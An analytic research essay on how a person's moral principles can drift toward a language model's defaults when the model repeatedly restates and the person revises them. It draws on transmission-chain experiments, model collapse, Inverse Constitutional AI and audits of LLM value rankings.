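Suppose, with invented numbers, that after fifty rounds a text that scored 0.8 ends at 0.40 and one that scored 0.2 ends at 0.28. The slope is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2 and the intercept is 0.24, so the attractor is at 0.24 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.30 and its strength over the fifty rounds is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If each round closed the same share of the remaining gap, the pull per round would be only about 3%, far below the one half in the promise example.

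All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. Looser instructions made attractors stronger, so they were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. In a follow-up with Llama 3 8B, asking for "radical" instead of "very minor" changes also strengthened them, except for length. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found something similar in repeated translation: distortion built up over the rounds, but restrictive prompts and temperature control reduced it. Extracting a principle probably lies somewhere between rephrasing and free composition, because the verdicts limit what the model can write without determining the exact wording.

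A straight-line fit can mislead, though. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity scores split into two clusters, so a single attractor between them would describe few of the texts. The four scores also don't capture most of what a principle means. "Keep promises unless someone's life is at risk" and "Keep promises unless keeping them is inconvenient" could easily score the same on all four.

First-round results predicted later ones poorly. When asked to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B in the first round, but more toxic text by the ninth.

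### Two models taking turns

Perez and colleagues also alternated Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in the same chain. The resulting attractor often lay between the attractors for each model on its own, but not always, and the researchers do not explain the exceptions.

The exceptions are surprising because a promise rate between 30% and 60% should never leave that range if one model always moves it part of the way toward 30% and the other always moves it part of the way toward 60%. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be wrong for real text.

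One possibility is that the estimate is wrong. The formula divides by 1 − s, so when the attractor is weak and the slope s is close to 1, a small error in s moves the estimate a lot. With an intercept of 0.03, a slope of 0.90 puts the attractor at 0.30, and a slope of 0.92 puts it at 0.375. Another possibility is that the properties of a text affect each other. Suppose one model tends to turn prose into lists, and the other writes prose when left alone but cuts any list it receives to a few words. Taking turns, they could produce texts shorter than either would produce alone. Nobody has shown that this happened with Mistral and Llama, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a person and a model taking turns will settle on something between what each would produce alone.

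### When the model itself is retrained

Retraining adds another way for a chain to go wrong, called model collapse. When developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, the new models lose rare words, facts and constructions. Zhu and Griffiths point out that their chains avoid model collapse because they involve no training. The text can still lose variety without retraining, as the coin chains showed.

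*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* retrained two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations. Every generation began from the same original model and learned from 50,000 passages written by the previous one, so the starting assumptions stayed constant, as the theorem requires. Much of the change looked like plain amplification of the models' biases. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of fifty sentence constructions had kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived.

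Llama 2's compositionality score, by contrast, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score measures how closely similarity of meaning goes with similarity of sentence structure. To test whether the rise came from cleaning up messy human text, the researchers also started from artificial text that was already regular. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

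The study argues that Ren and colleagues' steady amplification does not predict this rise and fall, and suggests that retraining reorganizes a model in ways that running a fixed-weight chain does not. That may be right, but the original theorem does not require every feature to move in one direction. For example, chains might start at "always keep promises", pass through "keep them unless someone faces grave harm" and end at "prevent harm first". The share of chains holding the middle principle would rise and then fall, even as the chains converge to their stationary distribution. In an induce-and-revise loop, the principle could likewise improve for a few rounds and then get worse.

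Filtering helped only when it selected for quality. The compositionality score stayed at 0.48 when the filter kept the 70% of passages that a larger model rated most useful to a reader, but fell to 0.33 when it kept a random 70%. Each condition had only five runs.

A chain can also develop a political bias without collapsing, so varied and fluent output doesn't prove that its political leaning hasn't changed. Wang et al. (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of political text and found a growing right-leaning bias, which persisted even when they mitigated the collapse. Different sets of neurons appeared to cause the bias and the collapse.

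### Chains that carry values

*ValueFlow* (2026) comes closest to a counterexample, but it tested a very short chain, in which three copies of the model Qwen3-8B planned, drafted and revised a piece of writing. When the planner was instructed to hold a particular value strongly, the text scored at least 6.89 out of 7 for that value at every stage, so the score fell by at most 0.11 points over the two handovers. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 3 and 4.

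However, the loss of 0.11 came after only two handovers, and it is about 3% of the distance between 7 and the ordinary score. If every two handovers had the same effect, fifty would close more than half of the gap. The actual loss may also be larger than 0.11, because the scale stops at 7 and a text can weaken slightly and still score 7.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) had GPT-3 summarize or explain longer-established texts, such as laws, political speeches and philosophical writings from several countries. The values in the output often differed from those in the original. The researchers chose many of the texts because the values in them differed from those common in the United States. The results are better evidence of how strongly a model can change a text's values in one step than of where repeated steps would lead. Nobody can repeat the experiment, because that version of GPT-3 no longer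 exists.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) followed much longer chains with newer models. Six models, four of them from late 2025, rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was useful. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models. They persisted through the longest run, of 101 rounds, although their wording kept changing.

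These are good candidates for model defaults, since nobody had supplied any values at the start. For the same reason, the runs can't show whether a model would overwrite values a person had supplied. They also record the text of the prompts, which may differ from how the models would behave.

Whether a run stopped depended mostly on the model. The two Claude models always declared that they were finished, and Claude Opus 4.5 typically did so within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. If a person's principles stop changing after three rounds with one model, that may be due more to the model's tendency to stop than to her principles being settled.

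None of these experiments starts with one person's moral verdicts and has the same fixed model restate the principle behind them each round. The light experiment has the right structure, since cases lead to a rule and the rule leads to new cases, but it doesn't involve moral questions. Stroganov's runs have the right kind of content but no original judgments. Most of the other models date from 2024 or earlier, and Cui and Yu found that even models from the same period could reach different end points on the same task.

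A direct test would take little work. A researcher could give a current model several invented sets of ten verdicts on promises, with eight upheld in one set, five in another and two in a third, and run the principle-only loop on each without human edits. If the final principles agreed regardless of the starting set, that would be good support, for that model and those cases, for the argument's first premise, that the model has a stable prior over principles. If the set with eight upheld still led to the strictest principle after ten rounds, there would be much less reason to worry about drift, even without human edits to counter it.

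## How the model's defaults enter an extracted principle

In the light experiment, the planted bias survived checks against the original examples because those examples fitted two rules equally well. A person's moral verdicts likewise almost never determine which principle underlies them, so the model has to fill in what they leave open.

### Three rules for ten verdicts

The person in the promise example ruled against two of the ten promises. In one, a woman had promised to keep quiet about her friend's heart medication. Suppose that in the other, a man had promised to keep quiet about his brother's chest pains. In the eight cases where the person upheld the promise, someone had promised to do something, such as attend a wedding, and keeping the promise caused a milder harm to a third person.

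At least three rules fit all ten verdicts:

- The harm rule: keep a promise unless breaking it would prevent grave harm to someone's life or health.
- The secrecy rule: keep a promise unless it is a promise to stay silent about a danger.
- The recipient rule: keep a promise unless breaking it would protect the person who received it.

An eleventh case would separate the harm rule from the secrecy and recipient rules. If a woman has promised her brother her savings for a deposit on a flat, and a cousin then asks for the money to pay for an urgent operation, the harm rule allows her to break the promise, but the other two do not. A twelfth case would separate the secrecy rule from the recipient rule. If a man has promised his sister not to mention the faulty brakes on a car she is selling, the secrecy rule allows him to speak, but the recipient rule does not.

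Each new case doubles the number of ways the verdicts could continue, so her ten verdicts are compatible with more than a million sets of verdicts on the next twenty cases.

Bayes' rule shows what decides between the three rules. If they all give her ten verdicts the same probability, the likelihoods cancel:

p(harm rule | d) / p(secrecy rule | d) = p(harm rule) / p(secrecy rule)

A model that starts by giving the harm rule four times the probability of the secrecy rule will still do so after reading the verdicts. More verdicts would not change those odds if secrecy, grave danger and benefit to the recipient coincide in every case. Extra cases weakened the model's pull in the earlier calculation, but that calculation estimated a single rate. The savings case alone would do more to separate the rules than any number of verdicts of the same kind.

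The same thing happens with real data. Findeis and colleagues warn that very different sets of principles can fit the same choices equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. When they extracted principles from people's choices between chatbot answers, three of six runs produced a principle favouring wordy or redundant answers. The people probably weren't looking for redundancy, so a principle's good fit doesn't show that anyone used it to choose.

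### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

Inverse Constitutional AI spells out every step of an extraction, which makes it possible to see where the model's preferences get in. A constitution, in this context, is a short list of written principles. The goal is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)),

where p_o stands for the person's original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it follows c. The formula contains the model, so the best constitution is the one that works best when that model reads it.

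The procedure works on pairs of texts, so each promise verdict would become a pair such as "go to the wedding" and "stay with the colleague", with her choice marked.

Extraction begins with the model looking at one pair at a time and proposing rules that could explain the choice. The person's choice determines which answer a rule must favour, but the model supplies the reason. From the medication case alone, it could propose a rule about health, secrecy or friendship. The prompt also asks for rules of ten words or fewer, and the harm rule has fifteen, not counting its label. By default there are two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt tended to produce too narrow a range of rules. When Findeis and colleagues used one neutral prompt on artificial choices that favoured false, useless and rude answers, agreement fell from 84% to 63%, though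 results varied widely between runs. Later steps can't add a rule that the model didn't propose at this stage.

Next, an embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, with similar sentences getting similar numbers, and an algorithm clusters the rules into groups. Neither step uses the person's verdicts. If "grave harm to life or health" and "serious harm" end up in the same group, the procedure treats them as duplicates, although the person changed the sentence because that difference mattered to her.

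A program then picks one rule at random from each group to keep, so a wording's odds depend on how often the model wrote it. If the model wrote "serious harm" nine times and her wording, "grave harm to life or health", once, hers has one chance in ten.

The testing step is the first to compare each rule with all of her verdicts. For every surviving rule and every pair, the model labels which side the rule favours or marks the rule as not applicable. A program then checks these labels against her verdicts, but the labels depend on how the model interprets each rule.

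The filter ranks the rules by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few. In the promise example, "keep promises" would score 8 − 2 = 6, while "protect life and health" would score 2 because it applies to only two cases. If the filter keeps only one principle, it drops the exception. It also discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, so if the person had judged fifty cases and only four involved a danger to life or health, the filter would drop the exception even if there were room for it.

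Much of the fit between the rules and the person comes from testing and filtering. Findeis and colleagues replaced both steps with random selection, using a set of human choices they had reversed to go against the model's preferences. Agreement fell from 66% to 41%, below the 50% expected by chance.

### What a high score leaves open

A constitution can reproduce nearly all of someone's choices without containing much information about that person. For the two users with personal constitutions, GPT-4o already matched 10 of one user's 12 choices and 8 of the other's 9 without a constitution. With their own constitutions, it matched 93% and 94% on average, a gain of about one choice for the first user and half a choice for the second. The test may overstate even these gains, because it used the same choices that had produced the constitutions.

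A model's agreement with human choices means little without a baseline measured without principles. Choices that oppose the model's preferences are more informative. On the reversed human choices, constitutions raised GPT-4o's agreement from 27% to 66%. The same constitutions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 36% to 39%, although its prompt required it to follow the rules wherever they applied. A written principle may therefore have almost no effect on a model whose defaults oppose it.

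The score can also be high because the same model writes and applies the principle. The model's second draft in the promise example is "Promises matter, but preventing serious harm comes first." If the model takes "serious harm" to mean a danger to life or health, it will reproduce all ten verdicts. A reader who thinks a sick colleague's miserable afternoon is serious harm would get the wedding case wrong. The draft no longer includes the person's own threshold, so the score is perfect only because the model happens to apply a similar one.

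Findeis and colleagues say their general prompt relies on the model's knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in a constitution. For individual users, they wrote a stricter prompt that forbids the model from following its own opinion. Another safeguard is to have a different model apply the principles. The best constitution that GPT-4o wrote for the reversed choices gave 70% agreement when GPT-4o applied it, but only about 59% and 60% with two Claude 3 models. Part of that gap may come from differences in how well the models follow instructions that oppose their training. A more direct check would be to ask the person to apply the principle to a few new cases and compare her verdicts with the model's.

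In the principle-only version of the loop, the model's threshold for "serious" can shape the principle twice, once when the model applies it and again when the model writes a new one from the results.

### Which values models favour

How much this matters depends on what the model tends to fill the gaps with. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had twenty people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had no instructions to ask about values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each and filled in a 57-question survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values on a six-point scale. A language model then answered the same survey on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

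The model's answer matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. If both had answered at random, the figures would have been about 17% and 44%. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, so the model's answers reflected something about these people, but its defaults could still have shaped many of them.

Yun and colleagues report that the model overestimated self-direction, the value of thinking and acting for oneself, and underestimated tradition. For self-direction of thought, the model was within one point 75% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.01, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every participant roughly the same high score would produce this pattern. A survey scale that measured the value poorly would also produce it, and participants' answers to the three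 questions on self-direction of thought were barely consistent with one another. For tradition, the model was within one point 54% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.15.

The model may have scored tradition low because people rarely talked about it, rather than because of a bias against it. People mostly talked to Day about friends, hobbies, work and daily life, and only 6% of the topics concerned culture. If the model treats silence as lack of interest, it will underestimate how much people value things they seldom mention. One participant rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Its explanation was fluent enough to make him doubt his own answer. An induce-and-revise cycle could go wrong in the same way if a person's ten cases never touched on something she cared about.

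The survey is also an imperfect standard. Five of the twenty participants thought the model's chart of their values represented them better than their own survey did, and some found that they had misread questions.

Other audits make models choose directly between values. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), nine models worked through 3,302 dilemmas, each becoming harder over five steps. Their usual order of preference was care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty and loyalty. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, and three models labelled the values in them, so the test may reflect some models' defaults.

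In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of wrongdoing that psychologists had written for people. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, read two violations at a time and chose the worse one. For four of the five, the pooled answers ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Violations of liberty came second or third, whereas they ranked next to last in Wu and colleagues' study. Both studies support a default in favour of preventing harm and against loyalty.

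If a model treats keeping a promise as a kind of loyalty, this default would favour drafts that put preventing harm first. Most people in an earlier experiment also ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, so many users might never notice the default. It would be further from the views of someone who takes loyalty unusually seriously, so that person's principle could drift more.

### One prior or several

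The argument's first premise is that a model has a stable prior over principles. An average preference for care doesn't establish this, because the model's choices could still change from one context to the next.

Wu and colleagues scored preferences from −0.5 to +0.5, with zero meaning no preference. Over the five steps, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for fairness rose from +0.026 to +0.182. Claude 3.5 Haiku's view of sanctity changed from a mild preference (+0.02) to a mild aversion (−0.083). Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 for every model. The order of the values mostly stayed the same while their strengths changed, though the paper emphasizes the shifts. The later steps also had higher stakes, so some of the change may be a sensible response to harder cases.

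The models' choices also depended on what they were shown. In the main experiment, each model saw the earlier steps and its own earlier choices. When shown each dilemma alone, the models tended to make short-term choices centred on care, and when shown all five at once, they often stuck rigidly to one principle. The defaults might therefore differ between a loop that shows the model its earlier drafts and one that hides them.

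Wasson and colleagues tested stability more strictly. They compared seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity, in two orders of presentation, which gave twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all. They took the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of asking repeatedly. They then checked whether the choices were transitive, meaning that if the model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. Since the choices were matters of probability, there were three versions of the test:

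| Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| Each choice follows one ranking at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| Each choice follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| The choices fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

These results count against a single prior. Suppose a model gave each value a fixed weight and chose between any two in proportion to their weights. With weights of 5 and 3, it would judge the violation of the heavier value worse five times in eight. Choices made this way always fit one ranking at least half the time, and they always fit a mixture of rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the mixture test, so at most 13 could have come from fixed weights.

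Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with the options in one order and as the second least serious with the order reversed.

A tendency to favour the first option might also hide a stable prior. A model with this tendency could fail these tests even if its weights were fixed, and averaging over both orders could then recover those weights. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over the two orders and all six levels of severity, four models produced a clean ranking. They consider it an artifact because it matched none of the individual sets. But because they averaged over severity at the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the instability came from position.

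The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and their consistency varied a lot. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking in ten of its twelve sets, six of them at the 90% level. Newer models, or models that reason before answering, might be more consistent.

Evidence from inside models suggests a different kind of stability, in how they distinguish between values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of 14 openly available models as they read about different moral violations. For a value such as care, it subtracted the average activity for other violations from the average for care violations to get a direction that represented care. Adding such a direction to a model's activity shifted its moral answers in predictable ways. The distinctions between values emerged during the initial training on text,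 and later training changed some of them. So these models represent care and loyalty as different things, but a model could distinguish the two reliably and still rank them differently from one prompt to the next.

### Why a chain doesn't need a ranking

A chain can have a long-run distribution even if the model's preferences are inconsistent. The theorem derives that distribution from a shared prior, but its proof relies on the standard convergence result for Markov chains, which does not require one. The probabilities of moving between principles only have to stay the same from round to round and meet that result's conditions.

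Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each round a program picks one of the other two principles at random, and the model compares it with the current one and 90% of the time keeps the one it prefers. The model prefers the harm rule to the secrecy rule, the secrecy rule to the recipient rule, and the recipient rule to the harm rule, so no ranking fits its preferences. If the current principle is the harm rule, the recipient rule replaces it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, and the secrecy rule replaces it with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. The other rules follow the same pattern, so in the long run each rule is the current principle in a third of the rounds, whichever rule came first.

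Now suppose that listing the two candidates in the opposite order in the prompt reverses only the preference between the harm rule and the secrecy rule, so the secrecy rule beats both alternatives. The chain leaves the secrecy rule with probability 10% and enters it from either of the others with probability 45%. Its long-run share s must therefore satisfy 0.10 × s = 0.45 × (1 − s), which gives s ≈ 82%.

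| Rule | Original prompt | Reversed prompt | Random order each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 33% | 5% | 21% |
| Secrecy | 33% | 82% | 54% |
| Recipient | 33% | 13% | 24% |

Reversing one of the three preferences changed the endpoint from an even split to a strong default. The last column shows that the averaged choices predict the endpoint if the program picks the order at random in every round, because the chain itself then averages over the two prompts. They can predict the wrong endpoint if the prompt never changes.

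Circular preferences would also leave a trace in a long chain. In a chain of identical learners who sample from their posteriors, the long-run probability of holding hypothesis h in one round and h′ in the next is

Σ p(d|h) p(d|h′) p(h) p(h′) / p(d),

where the sum runs over all possible data d. Swapping h and h′ leaves this unchanged, so the chain moves from the harm rule to the recipient rule as often as it moves back. With the circular preferences, it makes the outward move nine times as often as the return. A researcher who found such an imbalance in a long chain would have evidence against a single prior. Someone inside the loop might see a series of new principles and take it for progress, when she was going round in a circle.

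The first premise therefore need not assume that the model has a stable prior. Repeated rounds will drift toward a common endpoint if the model, the prompt and the way the program presents the cases stay the same, and the resulting chain meets the conditions for convergence. But that endpoint depends on the whole set-up, so two people with identical verdicts could get different principles from the same model because one of them listed the medication case first.

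## How a person's revisions and stored judgments change the endpoint

A person who edits the model's drafts turns the loop into a mixed chain, and the theorem doesn't predict where such a chain will end. Mixed chains tend to end closer to the expectations of whichever participant is harder to influence, rather than halfway between the person's and the model's.

### Stubborn learners count for more

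Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, simulated learners who estimated how often a made-up language followed a grammatical rule. Half expected the rule to hold 67% of the time, with a Beta(2,1) prior that has the weight of only three cases. The other half expected 9%, with a Beta(1,10) prior that has the weight of eleven. Each learner passed ten sentences to the next. Chains with only one type of learner settled at 67% and 9%, as the theorem implies. Mixed chains settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two expectations.

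In the mixed chains, the learners with the weaker prior adjusted much more than those with the stronger prior. They followed the rule 36% of the time, 31 points below their own expectation, while the learners with the stronger prior followed it 17.5% of the time, about eight points above theirs.

The learners' pulls account for these figures. With ten sentences per step, a Beta(2,1) learner has a pull of 3/13, or 23%, and a Beta(1,10) learner has a pull of 11/21, or 52%. If chance decides which type comes next, the average settles where the two pulls balance:

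(0.23 × 67% + 0.52 × 9%) / (0.23 + 0.52) = 27%.

Navarro and colleagues found that weighting each learner by the number of imagined cases in its prior didn't quite predict the outcome. Weighting by pull predicts the average in these Beta chains, because pull also depends on how much data each learner sees. The full spread of answers is harder to predict, and in the simulation it looked nothing like a blend of the two priors.

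A small minority can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had a uniform prior, and 5% had a Beta(100,1) prior, meaning they expected the rule to hold 99% of the time. The average expectation across all learners was about 52%, but the chain ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time. If each learner passes on a hundred sentences, the pull is about 2% for the majority and 50% for the minority, and the same weighting gives 78%. With only ten sentences, it would give 61%.

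A wider bottleneck, which passes more data between learners, therefore moves the endpoint toward the prior of the learner with the stronger prior. Navarro and colleagues found the same in a separate simulation with other kinds of prior. More data reduces every learner's pull toward its own prior, but the reduction is proportionally larger for a learner with a weaker prior. In a chain of identical learners, extra data only slowed the drift.

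When learners always picked the most likely hypothesis, the 5% minority biased toward the rule brought the whole chain to almost complete adoption of it within a hundred steps. Under this strategy, a learner with a uniform prior repeats the rate she observed. She doesn't shift the chain in either direction, so any biased minority eventually determines where it ends up. A person who approves every draft is in the same position as these unbiased learners.

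Mixing can also affect some features of the same material much more than others. Navarro and colleagues simulated learners who sorted eight items on a line into two categories. Some learners generalized widely from the examples they saw, and others narrowly. In separate chains, the two types differed in how lopsided their categories were and in how often they put neighbouring items together. In a mixed chain, the difference in lopsidedness almost vanished, but much of the difference in grouping neighbours remained. A loop could similarly preserve how often a person upholds promises but lose which kind of promise she is willing to break.

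### Australians, Americans and a drunk friend

Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked 124 students in Sydney and 196 American online workers which of four politicians would be prime minister afterwards. Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten led the main parties, while John Howard and Gordon Brown were retired prime ministers of Australia and Britain. Each participant received a recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had just had several drinks.

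Most of the Americans (60%) took the friend's advice. The Australians tended to choose Turnbull whatever the friend recommended, giving him 58% of their answers. The researchers then simulated chains in which each participant's answer became the advice given to the next. When all the participants were American, Brown was the most common answer, at 42%. Turnbull became the most common answer once somewhere between 10% and 20% of the participants were Australian. In chains that were 90% Australian, the remaining Americans chose him 47% of the time, although a separate group of Americans who received no advice had given him only a 28% chance.

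The Australians influenced the Americans because they were hard to persuade. The Australians knew more, so it was sensible for the Americans to defer, but they would have had just as much influence if they had been equally sure of a wrong answer. A model that returns to "serious harm" in every round has the same kind of influence over a person who is unsure of her wording, whether or not "serious harm" is the better standard.

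### When the person and the model take turns

In an induce-and-revise loop, the person and the model strictly alternate. The endpoint for that case follows from the definition of pull with a little algebra. Let m be the model's expected rate, w its pull, and v the person's own view. Suppose she restores a share r of the gap between each draft and her view, so that r is her pull. If the principle stands at x when a round begins, the model's draft is

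(1 − w)x + wm,

and her edit turns it into

x′ = (1 − r)[(1 − w)x + wm] + rv.

At the endpoint, x′ equals x. Solving for x gives

x = m + (v − m) × r / (r + (1 − r)w).

The fraction r / (r + (1 − r)w) is the person's weight in the endpoint, and the model has the rest. In the promise example, the model expects 30%, she upholds 80%, and the model's pull is one half:

| Share of the gap she restores | Endpoint after her edit | Endpoint after the model's draft |
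|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 51% |
| 1 | 80% | 55% |

The principle drifts all the way to the model's default of 30% only if she restores nothing. If she restores a tenth of the gap each time, it still drifts most of the way, to 39%, but if she restores a quarter, it stops at 50%.

Pushing back also makes the chain settle sooner, because each round multiplies the remaining distance from the endpoint by (1 − r)(1 − w). If she restores half the gap, her edited principle goes from 80% to 67.5%, then 64.4%, then 63.6%, and hardly moves after that. The argument's third premise was that the person resists weakly, but a conclusion as strong as "regardless of her initial judgments" requires that she hardly resist at all.

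The endpoint also depends on who acts last. When she restores half the gap, the loop settles at 63% after her edit and 47% after the model's draft. The final principle could therefore uphold most promises or fewer than half, depending on whether the loop stops before or after the model tidies up her final wording.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested where in a chain a person should act, using stories instead of principles. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, people took one of these roles and AI agents did the rest. Stories differed more from one another when people planned or revised than when they wrote the draft or reviewed it. Human revision lowered the stories' creativity ratings, but human planning did not, and the variety that planning added lasted through all the later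 AI stages.

The human plans could survive even if, as in the formula, the starting point has no effect on the endpoint, because the chains were short and the agents tended to keep and elaborate what they received, which means a low pull. Li and colleagues measured how much the stories differed, but did not measure whether each one still matched what its planner had in mind. Their results fit an early contribution lasting for a few steps, but they don't show what happens over many rounds.

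One of the formula's assumptions that could fail is that the person's pull stays the same however many cases the model works through. If it does, raising the number of implied verdicts from ten to a hundred cuts the model's pull to one eleventh, and someone who restores a quarter of the gap ends up at 69% instead of 50%. But if a hundred worked examples sway her more than ten would, her pull falls too. If her view is also less firm than the model's default, the longer list could do her more harm than good, as the wider bottleneck did for Navarro and colleagues' weaker learners.

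A more important assumption is that her view stays at 80% while she edits. Suppose instead that each time she reads a draft, her view moves a twentieth of the way toward it, and she then edits the draft to close half of the remaining gap. Her view falls to about 73% after five rounds and to 55%, halfway to the model's default of 30%, after about twenty. It keeps moving until it matches the draft, which happens only when both reach 30%. So a person can push back in every round and still drift all the way to the default, though at this speed few people would keep going long enough to get there.

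Real sentences may also behave less neatly than rates, as they did when Perez and colleagues alternated two language models.

### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

Her view might move toward the drafts because they seem to confirm it. Navarro and colleagues show the effect of such a mistake with twelve jurors in a civil trial, who take a straw poll by passing round a notepad. The paper is thin, so each juror can read the previous juror's vote. They have all seen the same trial, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff should win. The previous vote therefore contains no new evidence, but the jurors treat it as an independent opinion that is right 90% of the time.

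If the previous juror voted for the plaintiff, the next one's confidence in the plaintiff becomes

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 93%.

If the previous juror voted for the defendant, it becomes

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 14%.

Each juror then votes at random with that probability. A vote for the plaintiff is followed by one for the defendant 7% of the time, and a vote for the defendant is followed by one for the plaintiff 14% of the time. In the long run the plaintiff gets 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.069), or 67%, of the votes. The jurors have counted the trial twice, once directly and once through their neighbour's vote. The votes also bunch together, so the chance that all twelve go to the plaintiff is about 27%, compared with 0.2% for jurors who ignored the notepad.

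Navarro and colleagues call these jurors sheep. They also simulated goats, who ignore the previous vote and give the plaintiff a 40% chance. Juries with equal numbers of sheep and goats settled at 43%, close to the goats' opinion, because only the sheep adjusted.

A person revising a model's draft principles about promises can become overconfident if she takes the model's restatement of her own view as independent support. Suppose she is 60% sure that a promise should be upheld in a hard case. The model has read her other verdicts, and its draft also upholds the promise. If she treats the draft as a second opinion that is right nine times in ten, she becomes 93% sure, although the model may have got that answer from her.

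Usually the draft also contains some of the model's defaults, so double counting makes her more confident in a mixture of those defaults and her own judgments. Suppose she and the model each report a rate and the number of cases behind it. The model adds its ten imagined cases to those she reports, and she adds her ten verdicts to those the model reports. Neither subtracts the cases they had already contributed.

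| Round | Model's draft | Her view after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| 2 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |

After three rounds, her view seems to rest on seventy cases, though she has judged only ten, so new cases now affect it much less. If she judged ten more and upheld every promise, her rate would rise from 59% to only 64%. Starting from her original eight out of ten, the same verdicts would have raised it to 90%.

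*The Lock-in Hypothesis* formalizes this kind of loop. Its simulated people and model estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements and from one another's beliefs, without accounting for their own influence on those beliefs. Each weights the other's beliefs by a trust factor, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With one person and one model, both end up confident in a false answer if the product of their trust factors is above 1. Otherwise, the new measurements eventually outweigh the beliefs they exchange.

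The threshold is high for a single pair, since at least one of the two has to give the other more than full credit, but it falls as more people share the model. A person who has some doubts about the model's drafts is below it. But the result for trusting pairs below the threshold depends on a steady supply of new measurements, and the table has none. It isn't obvious what would count as a measurement of when promises should give way, but new cases judged without the model's help are probably the closest equivalent.

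### Showing the first ten verdicts every time

In the original-judgments version of the loop, if the model treats only the ten stored verdicts as evidence, every draft comes out at

(3 + 8) / 20 = 55%.

This is what the first round gave anyway. The drift therefore stops at its first-round size instead of continuing toward 30%.

If she makes no edits and the model also counts the latest wording as ten further verdicts, the drafts reach the same endpoint more slowly, going from 63% to 58% to 56%. Showing the model the same verdicts each time amounts to replacing its prior with its posterior after reading them, so the theorem still applies and the chain converges to that posterior.

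Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, derived a more general result of this kind. Griffiths and Kalish had assumed that the things people talk about carry no information about which language is likely. Perfors and Navarro dropped that assumption. A learner who sees many objects that fall into two clear groups, for example, might expect the language to have a word for each group. In their version each learner sees some events x from the world, drawn with probability Q(x), as well as the previous learner's words for them. The chain then settles at approximately

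π(h) = Σ P(h|x) Q(x),

where the sum runs over the possible sets of events. This is the posterior that learners would reach from the events alone, averaged over the events they might see.

The proof resembles the earlier one. If one learner's language follows π(h), her words for the next learner's events follow the probabilities that the next learner expects. Averaging over those words leaves the next learner with P(h|x), and averaging over the events gives π(h) again. The first step works only if each learner's events are representative, meaning they support roughly the same conclusions as any other learner's. Ten stored verdicts meet this requirement exactly because they are identical in every round.

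Perfors and Navarro also ran an experiment in which people learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. In one condition the sizes fell into two clusters, in another the shades did, and in a third both varied evenly. Every chain started with random words. After twenty people, the words divided the squares mainly by size where the sizes were clustered, and by shade where the shades were clustered. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the expected division and 0 is chance, the scores were about 0.70 in both clustered conditions. The evenly spaced squares scored close to 0 for division by size and for division by shade.

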